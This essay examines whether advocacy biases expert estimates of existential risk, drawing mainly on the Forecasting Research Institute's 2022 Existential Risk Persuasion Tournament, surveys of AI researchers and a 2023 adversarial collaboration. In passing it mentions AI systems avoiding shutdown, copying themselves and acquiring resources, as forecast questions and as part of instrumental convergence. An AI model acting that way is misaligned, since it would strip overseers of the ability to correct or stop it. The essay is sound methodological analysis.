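# Does advocacy bias existential-risk estimates? Evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

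## The 2022 tournament and the gap between experts and superforecasters

Many of the people who estimate how likely a global catastrophe is also campaign to prevent it by writing books, advising governments and raising money. This advocacy may bias their estimates. Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. (An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as by causing extinction.) Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg lead FRI, which asked 169 people how likely humanity was to die out by 2100 and offered them money for good arguments and good forecasts. About half were experts on particular dangers. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical, questions.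 At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

An advocate's estimate could be high for three reasons. First, there may be a selection effect. Someone who privately concludes that an engineered pandemic is likely to kill billions may take up the cause for that reason. Their reasoning may be sound, but people who looked at the same evidence and weren't worried have gone into other work, so the average among those who stayed is high. Second, the advocate may be engaging in what psychologists call motivated reasoning. Someone with ten years, a salary and most of their friends in a field may scrutinize arguments for calm more harshly than arguments for danger, and sincerely believe a number that a disinterested reader would not reach. Third, the advocate may state a bigger number than they believe,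 such as 10% instead of 1%, because people would ignore the smaller one.

The advocates may also be right. People may campaign about a danger because they have studied it and learned how bad it is, in which case the superforecasters' estimates are too low. Any of these explanations would lead an advocate to give a high estimate, so we can't distinguish them by comparing two group medians. It would help to know whether advocates change their estimates when someone argues against them, and whether they do so when money is at stake. The XPT offers some evidence on the effect of argument and very little on the effect of money.

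FRI did not record which participants were advocates, so a comparison of its two groups has to use expert status as a proxy for advocacy. The proxy is imprecise because it treats an expert who has never signed an open letter the same as one who runs a campaign.

### How the tournament worked

Karger described the recruiting in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). FRI wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert and in which field. The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier tournaments. FRI's project page lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (some of its forum posts swap the figures). Karger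 calls the experts a convenience sample because they were people willing to spend four months on the tournament, and many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on existential risk.

Each participant first made forecasts alone. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields, to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next, as Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Finally, the teams saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. FRI asked for written reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and collected more than five million words of them. The private first round recorded what participants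 thought before anyone tried to persuade them, so any later changes could be due to persuasion.

The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to answer the ones about extinction and catastrophe, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and some participants answered them all. FRI spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to human extinction. Extinction from AI meant that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The questions did not cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of events, which count as existential catastrophes on the usual definition.

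FRI paid for persuasion and accuracy separately. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash. For the shorter-run questions, FRI set aside grant money to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they report what they believe. This doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few people will think harder today for a small payment that far away, and a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to receive it.

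### Reciprocal scoring

A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a way around the problem, called reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The organisers pay forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. In the simplest form, they randomly split a pool of proven forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can score these predictions as soon as both teams have answered, without waiting until 2100.

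In an invented example, Ana, an AI expert, thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100. FRI asks for her own belief and her guesses at the superforecasters' and experts' medians. She answers 10%, 1% and 5%. The medians turn out to be 0.4% and 3%. If the penalty for each guess is the square of its error in percentage points, her total penalty is 0.6² + 2² = 4.36. If she had answered 10% to all three questions, it would have been 9.6² + 7² = 141.16. Her own belief adds nothing to the penalty in either case.

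Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts. This can encourage accuracy if those people are careful, cannot collude with the forecaster, and are themselves trying to predict careful people. The forecaster's best guess at their answer is then whatever the evidence best supports, so she has a reason to examine the evidence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that this holds only when the rules make collusion and lazy guessing unattractive. An experiment by Karger and his colleagues provides some support. They gave short-run questions to 1,500 members of the public. A third had no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. Both rewarded groups were more accurate than the unrewarded one, and they did about equally well. But superforecasters tend to be right on those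 questions. If the people being predicted are wrong about 2100, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching their error.

The commonly quoted XPT medians are answers to the unpaid question about participants' own beliefs, although FRI has also described the long-run forecasts as incentivised. No financial incentive therefore discouraged experts from overstating risks or superforecasters from understating them, but that isn't evidence that anyone did so. Participants worked mostly under anonymous usernames, which removed much of the usual reward for taking a position to impress others, though anyone who wanted to raise the published median could still have tried.

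According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the participants who did best at the paid task of predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weaker evidence than it appears for the idea that better judges worry less, because superforecasters scored higher by being better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have been comparing forecasts for years, and they may simply know each other.

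### The size of the gap

These are the final medians for 2100. The first two rows pool experts from every field, and the last two use AI experts only.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |

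Accounts of the XPT use the figure of 6% for two estimates that are easy to confuse. It is the pooled experts' final median for extinction from any cause, and also the AI experts' initial estimate for extinction from AI, which they later lowered to 3%.

The experts' median probability that AI wipes out humanity this century is nearly eight times the superforecasters', but the difference is less than three percentage points. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that whether the ratio or the difference matters depends on what the forecast is for. With a population of eight billion, the experts' median implies 240 million expected deaths and the superforecasters' about 30 million, a gap that could easily decide whether an expensive precaution is worth buying. Clancy treats the XPT as the gold standard for future biological catastrophe, and when he weighed the benefits of science against its dangers,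 his results depended heavily on which group he believed. But both medians for AI extinction are 3% or lower, so someone who only wants to know whether the risk is under 5% gets the same answer from either.

The two groups disagreed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what would follow. Under a definition that listed many capabilities, the experts' median arrival date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. According to FRI's analysts' summary of the written arguments, the worried participants expected progress to continue, doubted that engineers would get AI systems to act on human values, and thought people would hand those systems power anyway. The less worried expected progress to slow or regulators to step in. This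 looks like an ordinary disagreement about how the world works, but motives could still have influenced it, since temperament can easily affect forecasts about what regulators will do in 2070.

The AI medians are based on few people's forecasts. FRI recruited experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject, so it had more for AI than for subjects such as nuclear war, which had about ten. But when FRI surveyed participants after the tournament, only 21 to 23 AI experts answered its questions about AI extinction, compared with 78 superforecasters. Excluding participants who didn't answer lowers the experts' tournament median from 3% to 2% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.225%.

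Forecasts differed far more between individuals than between the two groups. Of the 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, seven were exactly zero, six from superforecasters and one from an expert. The middle 90% of the rest ranged from about one in a million to about 37%, and the highest was about 92%. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction, under a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The corresponding fifth of AI experts (a handful of people) put AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

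Time has not picked a winner so far. On 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* records overall parity between the groups, and FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

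### Four months of debate

FRI concluded that the attempts at persuasion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

The AI numbers don't quite fit that verdict. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio fell from twelvefold to about eightfold. But the superforecasters also moved down, further from where the experts had started. Karger notes that the narrowing is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they weren't, because participants argued in teams. News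 during those months may also have lowered the experts' worry. Karger himself thinks there wasn't much convergence.

Stubbornness is not good evidence that one side in particular was biased. An expert committed to a cause would hold out against good counterarguments, but so would an expert who had heard only weak ones. A superforecaster with a fixed dislike of catastrophic predictions would behave in much the same way.

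Some of the arguments were also weak. Karger, who read the debates as they happened, thought some conversations were excellent, while others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and they would then repeat the same points. In other exchanges, people pointed out facts that others had missed, and those others updated their views.

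Participants who commented under FRI's announcement gave similar accounts. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their team was about a dozen strangers, and many of the team's notes looked hastily written. Another participant doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had caused "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. Elsewhere, a participant recalled forecasters who rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

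Karger responds to the complaint about effort by saying that critics can make it about any study of busy people, and that the XPT got more engagement from its participants than earlier work on these risks had. That seems fair, but the tournament is still a poor test of whether good arguments can close the gap, because nobody knows how many participants encountered a good argument and took the time to think it through. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

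Experts dropped out of the tournament at a higher rate than superforecasters. One commenter under the announcement put the rates at 51% and 19%. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much, and that the final medians are close to what FRI would have got had everyone stayed. But he considers the dropouts a big problem for measuring change. A group's median can fall because its members were persuaded or because its most worried members left.

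## Selection: who was recruited, who took part and what they were shown

Dropouts change a group's median after a study has begun. Which careers people choose and whether they answer a researcher's email can also change it before the study starts, even if everyone reasons well.

In an invented example, a thousand researchers have read about some danger. Of these, 800 think it has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone and 200 think the chance is 10%. The worried researchers are more likely to work on the danger and to answer a survey about it. If 5% of the calm researchers and 40% of the worried ones do both, the survey gets 40 answers of 0.5% and 80 answers of 10%. Although nobody has exaggerated or misread any evidence, the mean rises from 2.4% among the thousand to about 6.8% among the respondents, and the median rises from 0.5% to 10%.

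Suppose there are 800 calm researchers and 200 worried ones, and 5% of the calm researchers and 40% of the worried ones end up in the sample. The sample then has 40 calm respondents and 80 worried ones. FRI reports the median, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers but doesn't correct this distortion, because the median jumps once worried people are the majority. Dividing the number of respondents in each group by that group's response rate would recover the original numbers. In practice nobody knows the rates, because calculating them would require the opinions of the people who didn't answer.

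If the 200 are worried because they studied the danger more closely, the lopsided sample's estimates may still be more accurate than those of the full thousand.

### Who joined the tournament

Tetlock's team posted a notice on an online forum for effective altruists. It described a tournament on "potential threats to humanity in the next century" and invited anyone interested to fill in a form that included questions about their views on existential risk. FRI also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. FRI ended up with 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

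About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism (EA) meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had worked directly on causes related to existential risk for more than 200 hours, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Both figures are indirect measures of advocacy. Hours worked is probably the better one, since anybody can go to a meetup once out of curiosity, but it would also include laboratory work on vaccines, which isn't campaigning.

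The 42% is evidence that the experts had closer ties to a community that takes these risks seriously, but not that the experts with those ties gave the higher estimates. FRI presented separate forecasts for experts in a question's own field and experts in other fields, but not for experts with and without ties to that community. Suppose 13 of the 32 AI experts had been to a meetup. If they also gave the 13 highest estimates of AI extinction, removing them would leave 19 people, whose median would be the tenth-lowest of the original 32 estimates and could be far below 3%. If the 13 were spread evenly through the group, removing them would barely change the median. The 42% also covers experts from every field, so the share among AI experts may have been higher or lower.

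Even a large difference between people who have attended meetups and those who haven't would be hard to interpret. People may go because they are already worried, or they may become worried after a few years of going, and a single count of who has attended can't distinguish between these explanations.

Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the most worried experts may have stayed out because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than forecasting it. He isn't very concerned, since the experts' estimates resemble those from earlier expert surveys. That is only partly reassuring, because experts busy reducing risks could have skipped those surveys too.

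The tournament may be missing the superforecasters who were least worried about existential risk. Three told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. These three alone would make little difference, because adding three forecasts of zero to a group of 89 would move the median down by only a place or two in the ranked forecasts. But others may have felt the same and ignored the invitation without telling Karger why.

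If Karger is right about both groups, the tournament understated the disagreement between experts and superforecasters as a whole, because the missing experts would have raised the experts' median and the missing superforecasters would have lowered the superforecasters' median. The EA ties could make the XPT's AI experts more worried than AI researchers in general, whom FRI never set out to sample. Karger describes the recruitment as somewhat ad hoc and thinks the experts may have been younger than most readers imagine. He would have preferred to invite a sample from a defined list of, say, 2,000 people.

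A commenter under FRI's announcement suggested that personality could also be a factor. Superforecasters already see themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but spending four months on one is an odd decision for a biologist or a machine learning researcher. The experts who agreed may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This is a guess, though FRI could test it by giving both groups a standard personality questionnaire.

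### Numbers that participants had already seen

An advocate's estimate can also influence people with no ties to the cause through anchoring, the tendency to shift one's own estimate toward a number one has just seen. FRI gave participants background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' first median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6%.

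One commenter attributed this to anchoring, suggesting that the experts were reluctant to stray far from 5%, while the superforecasters were better at resisting an anchor and noticed that most of the estimates came from people in the EA movement. The superforecasters' starting median was 0.5%, so anchoring can explain the gap only if the two groups differed in this way. A participant suggested instead that the earlier surveys had questioned people much like the tournament's experts, so similar answers were to be expected. FRI could distinguish these explanations by showing the list to half of a new group of experts and withholding it from the rest.

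Anchors can also lower estimates. A participant who put the risk of AI extinction at 22% suspected that many others had treated Ord's 10%, and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as the highest estimate a sensible person could give, and had stayed below it. A member of another team recalled that about an eighth of its forecasters used Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. The method is to break the risk into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. The participant who gave 22% suspected that this tends to produce answers of around 5% whatever the true risk is. Someone unsure about every step may put each one at a little above even odds, and six steps at 60% multiply to 4.7%.

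A survey of the public shows how much estimates can depend on the way the question is asked. FRI asked several hundred people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, about the same risks. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. FRI then asked them again, this time giving eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities and using odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause, a drop by a factor of 750,000, and 1 in 30 million for AI. By comparison, the experts and superforecasters, who persistently disagreed about AI extinction, were about a factor of eight apart.

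The examples were anchors too, so the low numbers may not be what people really believe. In further work FRI removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been trying to say "very unlikely" in whatever terms FRI offered them, and the original 2% could have meant the same thing. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

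Reference numbers can also improve estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the correct answer of around 1 in 50,000. We have no correct answer for human extinction, so nobody can say whether the public's second set of estimates was better.

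An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, admitted that the team had given this effect little thought when it designed the tournament and that the size of the drop surprised them. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that the effect would be smaller, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a nearly millionfold drop could still be large. An eightfold drop among the experts alone would erase the gap between them and the superforecasters. As of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the second version on experts or superforecasters.

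The experts could give small probabilities when they had something to base them on. For extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, experts and superforecasters both gave about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. This makes it less likely that the experts' AI estimates were high only because percentages confused them. An expert's considered view can still be anchored, for example if the expert settled on 5% years ago after reading someone else's 5%.

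The public's original answers suggest that people don't have to be committed to AI safety to put the risk of extinction from AI at a few percent. Respondents whom FRI recruited online, with no special connection to the field, gave 2%, much closer to the experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey that starts from a fixed list of people avoids some of the XPT's problems. The research group AI Impacts writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them answered in 2023. Karger prefers this kind of design in one respect, because readers know which larger group the respondents came from. But most of that larger group stays silent. About 17% answered AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of conference papers on machine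 learning, and got a response rate of about 10%. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

When response rates are this low, the people who don't answer can outweigh those who do. Field reports that roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. Suppose that 17% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 40% of those respondents give such an estimate. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from about 7%, if no nonrespondents agree with them, to 90%, if all of them do. The true share is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but the response rate alone doesn't narrow the range.

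Researchers can check for this problem by comparing people who answered with people who didn't on public facts such as citations, country and seniority. If the two groups look alike, a badly skewed sample is less likely. But this check is least able to detect differences in how people feel about AI, which matter most here, because two professors with the same number of citations can feel very differently about it. Keeping the subject out of the invitation helps more, because people then can't decide whether to answer based on how worried they are. FRI's public notice revealed the subject by mentioning threats to humanity and including a form about existential risk.

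Some evidence suggests that people who work on long-term AI risk respond to surveys more readily. A two-question survey sent to about 117 of them got 44 replies, a rate of 38%. That is well above the rates for AI researchers at large, a contrast similar to the one in the invented example. But two questions take far less effort to answer than a long questionnaire, which may account for much of the difference.

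Selection is strongest among the people who lead the field. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, allowed its organisers to publish their estimates. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34%. These respondents are probably closer to being advocates than the XPT's experts were, though the proxy for advocacy is still their position in the community, not a record of campaigning. Each of them had gone into the field, received an invitation, answered the survey and agreed to publication. Someone who put the probability at 0.5% would have had little reason to attend. The lowest estimate was 5%, which is higher than the median estimate among the XPT's AI experts.

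The 25% isn't directly comparable with the XPT's 3%, because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas and had given them essays promoting those ideas. The organisers accepted that the guests were a selected group, but replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. That dispute was mainly about which risks deserve more money. The organisers themselves warned that most people who work on existential risk have already concluded that it is serious.

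### Familiarity with the arguments

Field's results offer some evidence on whether people are worried because they know more. The 111 respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Those who knew least tended to be least concerned. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Familiarity with it had a weak correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in agreement. But of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% thought that people could always just turn off a misbehaving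 AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. If so, sceptical researchers would worry more if they learned more. But selection would produce the same pattern, because people who find the basic worry implausible have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Knowing the vocabulary also partly reflects community ties, since AI safety researchers use these terms and most other engineers don't. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey. When asked whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is strong agreement, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Some of the correlation may come from that small group.

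Field also ran an experiment that could have supported the learning explanation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of how years of safety research might change someone's views.

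## Motivated reasoning and commitment to a cause

Selection can raise a group's average even if every member reasons well. Motivated reasoning can't be observed directly, so to detect it we need some sign that people treat evidence differently when they have a stake in the answer. In their 2025 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues proposed that the failure of participants' forecasts to converge during the tournament is such a sign. They argue that this failure would be puzzling if participants had been methodically updating their probabilities on evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. People who make bad forecasts about 2100 will probably never find out, unlike those who make bad forecasts about next year.

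If so, people with strong views about AI should make ordinary forecasts about the near future but extreme ones about the distant future. Karger and colleagues found this pattern among "strong AI-risk proponents", who also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

### Extreme only at long range

How much the first result means depends on who counted as a proponent. The article's abstract doesn't define the term, but Karger described a very similar analysis in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. FRI ranked participants by their beliefs about AI risk, compared the top third with the bottom third, and found little difference between their short-run forecasts. If the article used the same method, a proponent is anyone with a high estimate, including people who have never done any advocacy. The proponents' high long-range estimates would then be true by construction,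 because they were selected for having them. The only real finding would be that they agreed with everyone else about the next few years.

That agreement fits the hypothesis, but in the same interview Karger gave an explanation that doesn't involve bias. The early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who expect very different futures can make similar forecasts for 2024. The short-run questions were also about things like spending on the largest AI training run, which isn't much of a guide to how governments will handle AI in 2070.

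The gap between two honest forecasts can also grow with the time horizon, even if neither person is less careful about the distant future. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 0.04% chance of wiping out humanity each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.005%. Over eight years their totals are about 0.32% and 0.04%, a gap of 0.28 percentage points. Over 78 years they are about 3.1% and 0.39%, close to the tournament's actual medians, and the gap is 2.7 points. The ratio stays at about eight, so a ratio that grew with the horizon would be better evidence for the hypothesis than a growing gap.

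FRI could run a fairer test with data it already has. It could group participants by the hours they had worked on existential risk, which don't depend on their forecasts, and check whether the ratio between the groups' forecasts rises from 2030 to 2050 to 2100. This test wouldn't be conclusive either, since someone might expect AI to be safe until it reaches a certain level of ability and very dangerous afterwards.

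### Overestimating other people's worry

The second result isn't circular, because a person can hold an extreme view and know that it is extreme. But most people overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. This doesn't require commitment to a cause. It can even be reasonable, since the fact that an argument convinced you is some evidence that it will convince others. An AI safety researcher whose colleagues mostly say 10% also has a misleading sample of other people's views.

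To show that proponents exhibit more than ordinary false consensus, we would need to compare them with participants who gave very low estimates. If those participants underestimated everyone else's worry by a similar factor, the result would be ordinary false consensus. If they guessed accurately and only the proponents were far off, commitment to a cause would be a better explanation, though having unusual colleagues could also explain the difference.

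The same habit could explain the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Suppose everyone guesses a number halfway between their own belief and the superforecasters' actual median of 0.38%. Someone who believes 0.01% guesses about 0.2% and misses by less than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who believes 20% guesses about 10.2% and misses by almost ten. If the penalty is the square of the error in percentage points, it is about 0.03 for the first person and 96 for the second.

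People with conventional views therefore tend to score better on this kind of test when the conventional estimate is low. A worried forecaster who knows that few people agree can still predict others' answers well. But the good predictors' low estimates of risk and the proponents' overestimates of others' estimates may reflect the same fact, so we shouldn't count them as separate evidence that worried people reason badly.

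### Nuclear war and asteroids

If experts exaggerate the dangers they work on, they should do so in fields other than AI too. This comparison uses expert status as a proxy for advocacy. The tournament's nuclear experts gave a median of about 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.074%. The experts' estimate was about seven times as high, close to the factor of eight for AI, though the gap in percentage points was only about a fifth as large as the gap for AI.

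Attachment to a field could produce this pattern, but so could knowledge of it. Nuclear specialists may worry more because they know more about false alarms and war plans. Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, which suggests that people agree more when they have a good base rate. We have geological evidence of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but no comparable record of nuclear wars or superhuman AI. However, FRI didn't recruit a group of asteroid experts, so nobody in the comparison had built a career on asteroids. A better test would be to ask astronomers who campaign for asteroid defence. If they also said about 0.004%, that would suggest that a good base rate limits bias even among committed people.

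Participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, which counts against attachment to a particular field as the main explanation. A biologist might gain from exaggerating pandemics but has no obvious reason to exaggerate nuclear war, and knowing a lot about viruses doesn't explain a high nuclear estimate either. In his interview, Karger said the correlation may come from a belief about how fragile the world is. Some people could be too pessimistic and others too optimistic, or the risks could really be connected, for example because better AI makes it easier to build biological weapons. He doesn't think the data can distinguish these explanations. Loyalty to the general cause of preventing extinction would also produce the correlation, and so would a tendency to give higher percentages for everything.

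### The 2023 follow-up

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller study that FRI ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, to find out why debate had changed so little. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good explanations. FRI expected the concerned participants to put existential catastrophe above 10%. To recruit them, it began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and is a large funder of work on AI risk. It then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI.

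The stand-in for advocacy is therefore a high estimate combined with a good reputation among people who work on AI risk. FRI chose the groups to disagree, so we can't infer anything about AI researchers in general from the initial gap between them. The funder's involvement gave the concerned side some capable representatives, which is useful for testing whether good arguments can persuade sceptics, but it also meant that an organisation with a view on the question helped choose who would argue for that view.

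The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's positions fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. FRI asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and arranged for them to question specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

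After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and nobody in their group raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three had lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. This is mild evidence against the idea that committed people notice only bad news. But part of the good news was that warnings like theirs were working, which an advocate would be glad to believe.

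FRI considered four explanations for the remaining disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, disagreed about the longer term, or had different views of how the world works in general.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other, because each could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the study noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics thought of extinction as needing a long chain of failures, which makes it look unlikely, but it looks likely if survival needs a long chain of successes. Missing this argument could matter more than missing some detail about AI.

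Events before 2030 explained little of the gap. The best question FRI found for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%. A yes would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. A no would leave Blake at about 0.2% and lower Yael to 19.4%. If a yes has about a 22% chance, a compromise between their own forecasts, the expected gap shrinks by only about one percentage point.

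Many participants on both sides could name evidence that would change their minds, which a closed-minded person shouldn't be able to do. But people can also interpret evidence to suit their views after it arrives. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture one that only technically meets the definition. Both could then accept the same headline in 2030 and keep most of their original views. This could be bias, or a sensible way to interpret the news in light of their other beliefs.

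Among the questions about events before 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers said their own estimates had halved, and would otherwise be about 32%. The median sceptic's estimate would stay at 0.1% either way, but would rise to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster's estimate reached at least 5% by 2030. Even for the group that found it more informative, each question's median value was less than 3% of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

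This could be group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it is more likely that participants trust these people's reasoning and would assume they had learned something important. FRI could test between these explanations by asking participants to imagine that the same people had changed their minds after reading evidence the participant had already seen. A large change in the participant's own forecast would then look more like deference, although a second opinion on old evidence still has some value. The concerned group would also respond more if superforecasters changed their minds than the sceptics would if safety researchers did, which doesn't suggest that the concerned group was unusually closed to outsiders.

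The groups' forecasts were much closer for the longer term. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

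This result counts against the hypothesis that people lean further towards what they want to believe when they are less likely to be corrected. No forecaster will be alive in a thousand years to be corrected, so the gap should have been widest on the thousand-year question. Instead, it shrank from a factor of more than 160 to a factor of 1.3. The comparison is imperfect because the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of bad outcomes. But it is hard to describe people who gave a 30% chance of disaster as unable to face alarming conclusions, although they may find a disaster in 2700 easier to accept than one in 2070.

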